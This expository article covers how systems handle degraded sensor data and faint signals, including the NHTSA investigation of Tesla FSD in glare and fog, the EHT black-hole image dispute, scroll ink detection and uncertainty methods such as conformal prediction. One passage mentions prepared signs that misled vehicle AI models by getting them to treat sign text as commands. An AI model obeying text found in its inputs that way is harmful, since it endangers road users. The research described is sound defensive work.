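The simplest way to handle a missing sensor stream is to fill it in, usually by assuming that objects keep moving as before. This works well for a fraction of a second. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it will be 3 metres nearer than predicted after one second and 27 metres nearer after three. The software therefore has to keep increasing the variance of its predictions for as long as the gap lasts.

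A learned model can also generate the missing data, for example by producing a plausible camera image from lidar data. The image may let software that expects a camera keep running, but it contains no new evidence about the road. If the lidar's distance estimate has a variance of 1 and the fusion software treats the generated image as an independent sensor with the same variance, the combined variance falls to 0.5 because the software has counted one measurement twice.

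A second approach is to blank out randomly chosen sensor streams during training, so that the network has to answer from the rest. If a developer drops the camera and the lidar independently, each in 20 per cent of examples, both are present in 64 per cent. The developer needs to remove the 4 per cent with neither, since they would only teach the network to guess. Training on blank frames prepares the network for a dead camera, but it may not prepare it for one facing the sun, which still sends images filled with white glare. Similarly, when Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on noise, its confidence on unfamiliar photographs hardly changed.

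The third option is a reduced mode, in which the vehicle changes its behaviour to suit what it can still perceive. One rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance D:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. If the cameras can detect a car 50 metres ahead, the software reacts in half a second and the brakes slow the vehicle at 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 78 km/h. If the system has to hand over to a driver who needs two seconds to react, it is about 55 km/h. This is the most cautious of the three and depends most on noticing the problem early. The software can detect a dead cable directly, but it has to infer glare from the image.

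### Tests with simulated weather and failed sensors

Driving researchers have built corruption benchmarks similar to ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detection models on three public driving datasets, with 27 kinds of artificial damage applied to the camera and lidar data. Models that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, and models that combined cameras with lidar held up better. Damage related to motion reduced accuracy the most for all models. Fusion can fail at the alignment step even when every sensor is working.

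Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, concentrated on models that turn the views from several cameras into a map seen from above. They tested 33 models on input with eight kinds of damage, including darkness, fog, snow, failed cameras and lost frames, each at three severities. Making extensive use of earlier frames improved robustness considerably, which makes sense because a car visible a second ago is probably still there. Models that did better on clean images tended to do better on damaged ones. *Beyond Accuracy* found almost no such relationship for satellite-type pictures under one kind of sensor noise, so the pattern may not hold outside driving.

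Both benchmarks mainly measure how well a model performs its task on damaged input. A car also has to recognise the damage in time to slow down or warn someone, and a model could score well on these benchmarks without being able to do that.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most important public case about how vehicles handle degraded sensor data concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a driver to supervise. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

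Tesla's FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021 and developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Without radar or lidar to check the cameras against, the software has to detect a degraded view from the images themselves.

NHTSA ended the first stage on 18 March 2026, having identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs two seconds to react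 travels 60 metres before braking, so a warning just before impact is of little use.

Most of Tesla's side of the case is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently. It argued that competitors could exploit the information and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that the confidentiality request covers all of a later response, so no public version of that response exists.

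Tesla's statements to NHTSA are known mainly from the agency's summaries. Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, so presumably it would not have affected the other six. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

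In April 2025 Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" prevented glare from degrading its cameras' performance. Raw sensor data can hold more levels of brightness than a processed image, so some improvement is plausible. But no processing can restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum reading. Glare is also only one of the conditions under investigation.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), applies the regulator's concerns to both the original and updated detection systems and adds six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

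The findings, which come from a search for crashes, show that the system can miss ordinary glare or dust. That is serious, but we can't tell from them how often it happens, because nobody has published how many times the system recognised poor visibility and warned the driver in time.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for everything related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone proves little. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It asked whether several public claims are accurate, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout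 conditions". NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was too poor for the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, still describes the investigation as open. According to the trade site Electrek, an Engineering Analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could last until September 2027, and it has historically been the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

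### Stopping when the data become doubtful

In the AULA-KI research project, a team at the University of Magdeburg has developed a method for stopping a vehicle when its sensor data become doubtful. heise's *Autonomous vehicles* describes tests of a partial software version on an EasyMile EZ10, a six-passenger shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. The software interprets the sensor data, estimates their reliability, and reacts when reliability falls below a threshold. It reliably detected interference from fog, rain and snow, and partly compensated for moderate rain and snowfall. When heavy rain or snow made compensation impossible, the shuttle was supposed to come to a controlled stop, which project leader Christoph Steup says it did quite reliably.

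Steup also says that the system erred on the side of caution. A system could detect all the bad weather by stopping in every shower, and the article gives no rate of missed faults or needless stops, so it is hard to judge how much caution the result required.

Tests in fog give some indication of how the software will handle future fog, but past tests are a weaker guide to deliberate interference, because an attacker can look for whatever the software handles worst. Jamming drowns out the real signal and may make a sensor look faulty, but deception can leave every sensor working normally. heise mentions experiments by researchers in California and at Johns Hopkins University in which prepared signs misled AI models for vehicles in up to 95 per cent of cases by getting the models to treat their text as commands. A check for poor sensor data would be little use there, because the cameras captured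 the signs clearly.

Even without attackers, a cautious threshold produces many false alarms, because sensors work properly most of the time. Suppose they are blinded in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the others. The vehicle will make 99 necessary stops and 999 needless ones. A less cautious threshold might cut the needless stops to 100 but catch only 80 of the 100 blinded minutes. The cautious threshold is clearly better for a slow shuttle on a test site, but on a motorway the needless stops it causes could be deadly.

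Two drivers died in October 2025 when other vehicles hit their Teslas, which had stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona with driver assistance on (Lambert, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, 2026). Tesla withheld its account of both crashes, and the public records don't explain why the cars stopped. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) lists false braking, a medical emergency and a driver falling asleep as possible causes. The deaths show how dangerous a stationary car in a live lane is, but they aren't evidence that poor sensor data caused the stops.

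This drawback gives a manufacturer a legitimate reason to make a detector less sensitive, but a less sensitive detector is also more likely to miss glare. In one of its requests, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. Tesla received the extra six weeks to answer this and seven other questions.

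## Faint signals in science: separating a finding from an expectation

Scientists can spend months reanalysing a faint signal, but they usually can't check the result against a known answer. For example, nobody has seen the black hole they are imaging or opened the scroll they are scanning. Scientists also often have a clear idea of what they hope to find, and this can influence the result through a template, the training examples or the choice of which picture to publish.

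### Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy works out the shape of a protein from thousands of very noisy images. Researchers align the images and average them, so that the noise cancels and the protein remains. Alignment often relies on a template, a picture of what the protein should look like. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse what happens if the images contain no protein at all:

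1. Choose a template, such as a photograph of Einstein.
2. For each image of pure noise, find the shift at which it best matches the template.
3. Move the noise image by that amount.
4. Average all the moved images.

Without the second and third steps, the average would fade to a uniform grey. With them, it looks like Einstein.

The reason is that the second step picks the best of many chance matches. Suppose the match scores for different shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The best of d independent scores then exceeds the average by roughly

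σ√(2 ln d)

An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 possible shifts, for which the formula gives 4.3σ, though the exact figure is nearer 3.9σ. Every noise image therefore contributes a slight resemblance to the template, and the rest of the image is random and averages out.

The resemblance is invisible in one image because it comes to only about 0.04σ per pixel when spread over 10,000 pixels, compared with noise of σ. Averaging 10,000 images reduces the noise to 0.01σ but leaves the resemblance at 0.04σ, which is four times the noise. The effect is weaker for a real portrait, because its large smooth areas give neighbouring shifts similar scores, but collecting more images still makes the false Einstein clearer.

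Balanov and colleagues prove this by splitting the average into wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). Phases largely determine where edges and contours appear. As the number of images M grows, the phases approach those of the template, and their mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M. The strengths need not match, so the average usually resembles the template without copying it exactly. The proof assumes a simple kind of noise, but for other kinds the average still correlates positively with the template.

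The effect was central to a dispute over an HIV protein structure published in 2013. Critics asked whether the images contained any protein or only noise, and one of them titled his reply "Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise". The team defended its structure in the same journal.

The template can also influence the result at steps other than alignment. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines software that searches large noisy images for particles and may select patches of noise because they resemble the template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to repeated refinement, in which each result becomes the template for the next round.

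Balanov and colleagues recommend smooth templates, independent reconstructions and other consistency checks. If the template has no fine detail, any fine detail in the result must come from somewhere else. Researchers can also run their whole procedure on pure noise, as in an empty-input control, to see whether the protein still appears.

### A ring in M87

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to image the surroundings of black holes. Each pair of telescopes measures one wave pattern in the brightness of the sky:

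V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) exp[−2πi(ux + vy)] dx dy

where I is the brightness at position (x, y), and u and v describe the separation of the two telescopes as viewed from the source. In April 2017 the array observed the centre of the galaxy M87 from five sites, which gives ten pairs of sites at any moment. The Earth's rotation changed their separations and added more patterns, but most were still missing. The feasible set was therefore large, and any single image depended on further assumptions, such as how smooth or compact the source was.

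*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes how four teams made images for seven weeks without discussing them with one another. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds a picture from points of light, and two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness. All four found a ring that was brighter on its southern side and about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the apparent size of an orange on the Moon. The ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it varied substantially between teams.

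The collaboration then tested three imaging programs on simulated observations of a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, all designed to produce signals similar in strength to those from M87. A combination of settings passed if its images of M87 fitted the real data and its images of the simulated sources were, on average, close enough to the known truth.

| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations passed |
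|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP (uses CLEAN) | 1,008 | 30 (3.0%) |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 (4.2%) |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 (4.9%) |

Settings chosen partly for their success with rings might produce rings from any data. To check this, the collaboration left out one shape at a time, chose settings using the other three and tested them on the one left out. All three programs still recovered the disc with settings chosen without it.

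The four test shapes shared some features, including their total brightness and a width of no more than about 70 microarcseconds. The two stages also weren't fully separate, because in the second stage DIFMAP looked for light in an area based on the structure that the early images had in common, although the collaboration tried several diameters.

### Could every team have made the same mistake?

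*The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), by Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues, argues that the ring is an artefact. It attributes the ring to the sparse set of telescope pairs, which favours structure about 40 microarcseconds across, and to a narrow field of view, which strengthens that tendency. Four teams working independently would not have exposed the problem because they all used the same data. Miyoshi and colleagues also report producing 40-microarcsecond rings from simulated observations of a single point.

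The collaboration replied that the critics had a "flawed understanding" of its data and methods, and that rings appeared under a broad range of assumptions, including about the field of view. *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) disputes how broad the range was, because the accepted images in one of the collaboration's figures used only diameters of 60, 70 and 80 microarcseconds. In the full DIFMAP survey, 29 of the 30 accepted combinations used those diameters and one used 90. The critics have a point about DIFMAP, but the other two programs also produced the ring, using a field 128 microarcseconds wide with looser limits inside it.

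Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *Black hole ring images from PSF structures*, also examine Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The rings in the published images measure about 42 microarcseconds for M87 and 52 for Sagittarius A*. Each size matches a typical spacing in the point spread function, the pattern that the array would record from a single point of light. The sizes also agree with what theory predicts from the black holes' masses, so the match is a reason for suspicion but not proof of an artefact. The simulated disc is better evidence, and it counts against an artefact, because it had the same telescope coverage as M87 and did not become a ring. That test can't rule out a fault in the real data that was missing from the simulation.

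*First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that five teams working independently on images of Sagittarius A* all found a feature about 50 microarcseconds across. Many of their images contained a ring, but some teams also produced images without a ring that fitted the data reasonably well. A single team that found a ring first might have stopped there and never found the alternatives.

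### Changing what the program expects

Later reconstructions of M87 use machine learning, which makes the prior more detailed. *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) presents a program that learned from a large library of simulated black holes. It reduces the library to a set of basic images c₁, c₂ and so on, and builds its answer as a weighted sum:

I = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

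PRIMO builds an image as a weighted sum of components learned from simulated black holes. The data determine the weights, but the program cannot produce an image that isn't a sum of these components. Its picture of M87 is sharper than the earlier ones. In *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022), the program recovered known images very well from simulated observations, but those images were also of simulated black holes.

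*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) examines the assumptions built into the simulations. The assumed spin of the black hole hardly matters, because a program trained on simulations with one spin can reconstruct images of black holes with other spins. The simulations also assume masses around 6.5 billion times that of the Sun, which affects the size of the simulated images. PRIMO's picture may well be the best available if M87 contains a black hole like the simulated ones, but the picture is weak evidence that M87 contains such a black hole.

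A more informative approach is to keep the data fixed and change the prior. *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (2024) does this with diffusion models trained on different collections of images, including CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and a set of simulated black holes. The resulting images of M87\* looked strikingly different, but they all had a ring with one side brighter than the other. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of black holes, so the ring probably comes from the measurements. The features that changed from model to model came largely from the priors. A calibration error in the shared data could still affect every image.

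### Reading scrolls without knowing Greek

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum. Unrolling the scrolls can destroy them, so researchers scan them with X-rays, trace the rolled sheet in the scan and flatten it on a computer. Most of the ink is carbon, like the charred papyrus, and is often too faint to make out, so researchers need a neural network to find it. A network trained on Greek text might turn faint marks into plausible words, much as Whisper turns noise into subtitles.

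*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes two restrictions meant to keep an ink-detection network from filling in text it expects. The network processes pieces of the scan about 0.6 mm wide, roughly a tenth of the height of a line of text. Its training labels mark only where there is ink, not which letter or word the ink belongs to. The first labels came from fragments that earlier scholars had opened, where the writing is clear in infrared photographs. The network could still learn that ink tends to form strokes, but it has too little context to complete a word.

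This separation became less strict as the work went on. The network, which had been trained on fragments, found some ink in the scroll PHerc. 1667 before training on any of it. To find more, the researchers retrained the network over five rounds on its own predictions, which an expert had first selected and refined. An expert who knows what Greek letters look like could favour marks that resemble them. Encouragingly, more text became visible in a column kept out of the training, but nobody had a record of the true ink there, so the researchers could judge the improvement only by eye.

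Nine papyrologists then transcribed the scroll. They accepted a reading if it met three conditions:

- The traced surface followed the papyrus closely.
- The letters looked the same in repeated renderings or runs of the network.
- Specialists had endorsed the reading independently or had resolved it by consensus.

The first condition matters because tracing software can jump from one layer of the roll to the next and join real ink from two different passages. Independent endorsement is better evidence than consensus, since one reader's guess can persuade the others. The papyrologists left 33 of about 860 square centimetres undeciphered, although traces of ink remain there.

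Their notation also marks where they relied on expectation. A dot under a letter means it is uncertain, and square brackets enclose letters restored where the papyrus is lost. The title of another scroll, PHerc. 139, begins "Phi[lod]emou", meaning "of Philodemus". The scholars supplied the three bracketed letters from their knowledge of the name. A sharpened photograph doesn't mark which details were filled in this way.

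A third scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, provides the best test. In 2023 the winners of a public contest, the Vesuvius Challenge, used a network to read several of its columns from a scan with 7.91-micrometre pixels. A new scan at 2.4 micrometres shows the ink directly, as bright deposits on the papyrus, and these deposits match the text read in 2023. Ink in the other two scrolls is harder to distinguish, so their readings depend more on the restrictions and on the papyrologists. The evidence for all three comes from the project's own researchers.

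### Pictures from shuffled brain scans

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct what people see from scans of their brain activity. In the usual system, a translator converts the scan into a list of features, and a generator turns those features into a picture. If the generator is a diffusion model, the picture will look realistic even when the features are wrong.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. Both systems learn to predict features of a written description of each image. In one test, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the readings of each small block of brain tissue separately across the scans for the test images, so that the scans no longer contained any information about which image the person had seen.

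StableDiffusionReconstruction's developers generated five pictures per scan and published the one most similar to the true image. When Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with shuffled scans, they also got convincing pictures. As in Einstein from noise, the resemblance comes from choosing the best match. The best of five random scores is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and good matches were easier to find because the test images resembled the training images. Brain-Diffuser's developers did not select their pictures this way.

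Both systems were trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people viewing images. The images fall into only about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same groups appear in the training and test sets. On a second dataset, designed to avoid this overlap, both systems did much worse and produced realistic scenes even when the person had seen simple geometric shapes. An older method called iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets.

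The translator's mathematics helps explain the failure. With a common type of linear regression, the predicted features ŷ for a new scan are always a weighted sum of the features y₁ to y_N of the training images:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The new scan can change only the weights, so if the training images cover too few kinds of scene, the prediction stays close to those kinds. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole group of images, such as skiing, from the training data, the translator often failed to place a single image from that group correctly.

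A popular score hid this problem. It measures how often the prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image chosen at random. Suppose the test images fall equally into k groups, the system can't distinguish images within a group, and it picks correctly between groups with probability q. Its score is then

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

When q = 1, a system that can identify only an image's group scores 75 per cent with two groups and 98.75 per cent with 40. Shirakawa and colleagues set a harder test, in which the prediction had to be closer to the true image than to any of 8,859 training images. Predictions of the features that Brain-Diffuser takes from the image-and-text model CLIP passed almost 0 per cent of the time. Predictions of the kind of features used by iCNN did moderately well, so the scans contained information about individual images that the CLIP features missed.

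Shirakawa and colleagues also bypassed the brain scans and gave the generators the correct features. The pictures had the right subject but did not closely resemble the originals, so even a perfect translation of brain scans into features would not have produced accurate copies. They conclude that the two systems mostly identify a familiar category and then invent a picture of it. Recognising the category from a brain scan is still an achievement, but the picture makes it look as if the system has recovered much more.

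### Errors that survive the checks

Independent teams protect against mistakes that each team makes separately. If each of four teams had a 10 per cent chance of producing a false ring through its own error, all four would do so only once in 10,000 cases. But if there were also a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in the shared data produced a false ring for everyone, the chance of all four teams producing one would be just over 5 per cent, and adding a fifth team would barely reduce it.

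Simulated data can reveal an error common to all teams if the simulation reproduces its cause. If the simulation and the analysis use the same wrong forward model, the analysis will pass the test but still produce a wrong image from the real data. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration reduced this risk by comparing its simulator with a second one that modelled the weather and pointing errors in more physical detail. The results were similar, though neither simulator could test for a problem that nobody had thought of.

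Running a method on pure noise shows whether it can produce a result when there is no signal. A method that passes this test may still distort a faint signal towards the template. The artificial noise also has to resemble real noise. Shuffling each block of a brain scan separately, for example, destroys the normal relationships between neighbouring blocks, so a system might fail differently on shuffled scans than on real ones.

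Keeping Greek out of the ink detector doesn't remove it from the process, because the papyrologists who decide which marks count as letters can read Greek. The restriction probably has a drawback too, since a network with more context might recover letters that the current one misses.

All these checks reuse the original recording or replace it with an artificial one. The new scan of PHerc. Paris. 4 was a separate measurement, so it could have contradicted the 2023 reading even if every earlier analysis had agreed. The equivalent for M87 would be to observe it with additional telescopes, which would measure some of the patterns that the 2017 array missed.

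## Estimating uncertainty and declining to answer

Often no one can take a second photograph or scan, so a system must either answer from the first one or decline. That choice requires an estimate of uncertainty, and ordinary confidence scores are a poor estimate when the input is damaged. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) surveyed vision applications ranging from fruit-picking robots to chest X-ray classifiers and found that most had no proper estimate of their uncertainty. Better estimates exist, but each has a drawback, and most become less reliable as the input gets worse.

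### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the standard deviation of those predictions as the ensemble's uncertainty. The predictions tend to be similar for inputs that resemble the training data and may differ for others.

Suppose ten networks read the fifth character of a blurry license plate. If each gives B a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is zero. If five give B a probability of 0.99 and the other five 0.01, the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.49. The doubt comes from the photograph in the first case and from gaps in what the networks have learned in the second. The standard deviation doesn't measure the doubt that comes from blur, so a user needs the averaged probability too.

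Training and running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as one. Ensembles stayed the best calibrated on damaged images in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, which may justify the extra computation. But networks trained on the same traffic learn much the same prior. Given the dead camera's black frame, all ten should give B a probability of about 0.80, and their agreement would add no evidence about the plate. Rudner and Toner warn that nobody can verify that an ensemble's networks will disagree on a particular input the ensemble gets wrong.

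Developers sometimes build an ensemble and then ignore disagreement among its models. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a breast cancer detector that combined three networks solely to improve accuracy. A physician could have treated disagreement among the networks as a warning.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, and the Monte Carlo version leaves it on afterwards. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-guided Confidence Evaluation for Semantic Segmentation of Marine Debris*, applied it to a network that assigns each pixel of an underwater photograph to one of 22 classes, such as bottle, net or starfish. The procedure has four steps:

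1. Run the photograph through the network T times, with different units switched off each time.
2. For each pixel, average the T probabilities of each class to get μ.
3. Compute the variance of those probabilities, σ² = (1/T) × Σ (p_t − μ)².
4. Compute the entropy of the pixel's class probabilities, H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and about 3.1 if all 22 are equally likely. Jeon and colleagues used 20, 50 and 100 passes, and chose a light network because an underwater robot has little spare computing power.

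Their network outlined bottles, cups and clothing well, but nets, ropes and starfish poorly. Comparing entropy with accuracy for each class can reveal where the network is confidently wrong. That comparison requires labelled photographs, so a robot can't make it during a dive. If the network is confidently wrong about a net, its entropy is low, and the robot has no reason to slow down or call a person.

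The spread also depends on how many units the developer switches off. For a single unit, with the usual rescaling, the variance is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate. Raising the rate from 10 to 50 per cent therefore makes the variance nine times as large for the same photograph.

### The spread of posterior samples

To estimate the uncertainty in a reconstructed image, a user can run a diffusion model repeatedly and compute how much each pixel varies between runs. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion posterior sampling took 82 seconds per image, about a hundred times as long as one of the faster learned methods they tested. At that speed, twenty samples take about 27 minutes.

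The spread of the samples is only as reliable as the prior. Iagaru and colleagues point out that a wrongly specified prior can bias the posterior. If a model's training data contained no scar tissue and the recording contains only a faint trace of a scar, the samples may all show healthy tissue there, so their spread will be small even though they are all wrong.

Even with a good prior, a small spread can mean either that the recording determines the pixel or that the prior is so narrow that the recording hardly matters. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, object to using the posterior standard deviation for this reason and propose measuring the two contributions separately.

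### Comparing the data with the prior

Their method uses Fisher information, which here means how sharply the logarithm of a probability curves downwards around the chosen reconstruction. A sharp curve means that even a small change to a pixel makes the image much less probable. For a bell-shaped distribution the information is 1 divided by the variance, and the information from the recording and the prior adds up. Two pixels can then have the same posterior spread for opposite reasons:

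| | Information from recording | Information from prior | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured pixel | 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Poorly measured pixel | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |

The recording supplies 99 per cent of the information about the first pixel and 1 per cent of the information about the second. Sampson and Melchior calculate the difference for every pixel as follows:

1. Find the image x that maximises log L(x) + log P(x), where L is the likelihood of the recording and P is the learned prior.
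2. Compute the second derivative of each term with respect to each pixel and reverse its sign. This gives F_data and F_prior.
3. Subtract: ΔF = F_prior − F_data.
4. Display ΔF as a map. Positive values mark the pixels that depend more on the prior.

A complete table H of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of pixels, would have a trillion entries for a one-megapixel image. Sampson and Melchior need only its diagonal, which has one entry per pixel, and estimate it with random numbers. They draw a list z of values that are each +1 or −1, compute the product Hz without building the table, and multiply the result by z again. For pixel i this gives

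z_i × (H_i1 z_1 + H_i2 z_2 + …) = H_ii + terms that average zero

because z_i² is always 1. Averaging over many random lists leaves H_ii. On a laptop, the calculation for one galaxy image took about 1 millisecond for the likelihood and 260 milliseconds for the prior, far less than drawing even one diffusion sample at the speed Li and colleagues measured.

In a test, Sampson and Melchior deleted the right half of a telescope image of a galaxy, then reconstructed the galaxy using a diffusion model trained on about 600,000 galaxy images as the prior. The map correctly attributed the left half of the reconstruction to the data and most of the right half to the prior. When they used the whole image, the data dominated the bright centre and the prior dominated the faint outskirts.

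Near the galaxy's centre, however, the score for the deleted half was close to zero. The prior contained little information about the brightness there, and the recording contained none, so the difference was small. A user could mistake the near-zero score for an even balance of evidence. Dividing F_data by the total would avoid the confusion, because the result would be zero wherever the recording contributed nothing.

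A more serious problem with using only the diagonal is that it can attribute to the data what comes from the prior. Suppose the sensor that measures the sum of two pixels has a noise variance of 0.01. The reading's information about each pixel taken separately is 100. If the prior's information about each is 1, the score is −99 for both, and the map attributes both to the data. But the reading contains no information about the difference between the pixels, so the estimate of that difference depends entirely on the prior. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) recommends comparing data and prior information along directions that combine pixels instead of pixel by pixel. In this example, the ratio of data to prior information is 200 for the sum and zero for the difference.

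Sampson and Melchior justify the shortcut by noting that the other entries are typically small in imaging. That is reasonable for a masked photograph, where each pixel is either present or missing, but it seems much less safe for a shortened MRI scan, where each measurement combines information from the whole image. The method also requires an accurate prior model, because taking another derivative amplifies the model's errors.

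### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It makes no attempt to work out why a system is uncertain, and instead uses the system's past errors to set a margin. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image:

1. Set aside n images with known distances that played no part in training.
2. Run the network on them and record each error, s_i = |true distance − estimate|.
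3. Sort the errors and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the smallest as the margin q. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate.
4. For each new image, report the estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2 metres and the network estimates 40 metres for a new image, the reported range is 38 to 42 metres. The guarantee is

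P(true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, we add the new image's unknown error to the 99 known ones. If all 100 images come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, ignoring ties. It is no larger than q if it takes one of the first 90 places, which happens 90 per cent of the time.

This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or its errors to follow a particular distribution. An inaccurate network gets a wide margin. The method needs no retraining, and nine calibration images are enough for a 90 per cent guarantee, although q is then the largest of the nine errors. With eight images, q would have to be the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite margin would keep the guarantee.

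The guarantee fails if the calibration images were clear and the new ones are foggy, because errors on foggy images are more likely to land near the end of the list. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero. If fog doubles them all, the system still reports a range of plus or minus 2 metres, but that range covers 59 per cent of cases instead of 90. If fog triples the errors, the range covers 42 per cent.

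Losses are larger in real tests. In *Predicted Class Correction*, the label sets nearly always missed the right answer when the contrast was severely altered. Rudner and Toner note that users often can't detect when the method's assumption has failed, and that it fails in exactly the situations where people most want a reliable estimate of uncertainty.

Including foggy images in the calibration set only partly solves the problem, because the guarantee holds only on average across all images. If one image in ten is foggy, a system can cover every clear image, miss every foggy one and still reach 90 per cent. A separate margin for fog would fix this, provided the system can recognise fog and the developer has enough foggy examples. A developer who knows how conditions have changed can also give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones, but this doesn't help if none of them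 do.

### Margins for whole images

Angelopoulos and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to reconstructed images in 2022. As Li and colleagues describe it, a network first predicts an interval for every pixel, and a calibration step then scales all the interval widths by the same factor. The user chooses α and a second tolerance, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the true pixel values.

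That guarantee applies to pixels, but a doctor is usually interested in objects. With α = 0.1, a 320 × 320-pixel scan may have 10,240 values outside their intervals. A 20 × 20-pixel lesion has only 400 values, so the intervals could miss all of it without violating the guarantee.

Li and colleagues' own method, the Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric (CHEM), looks for false structures instead of false pixels. It uses wavelets, which divide an image into small patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. The strength of each pattern is a number called a coefficient. CHEM sets a margin R_j for each coefficient j with the same rank rule, and then scores new test images by

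H_j = min{ max(|reconstructed coefficient − true coefficient| − R_j, 0), θ }

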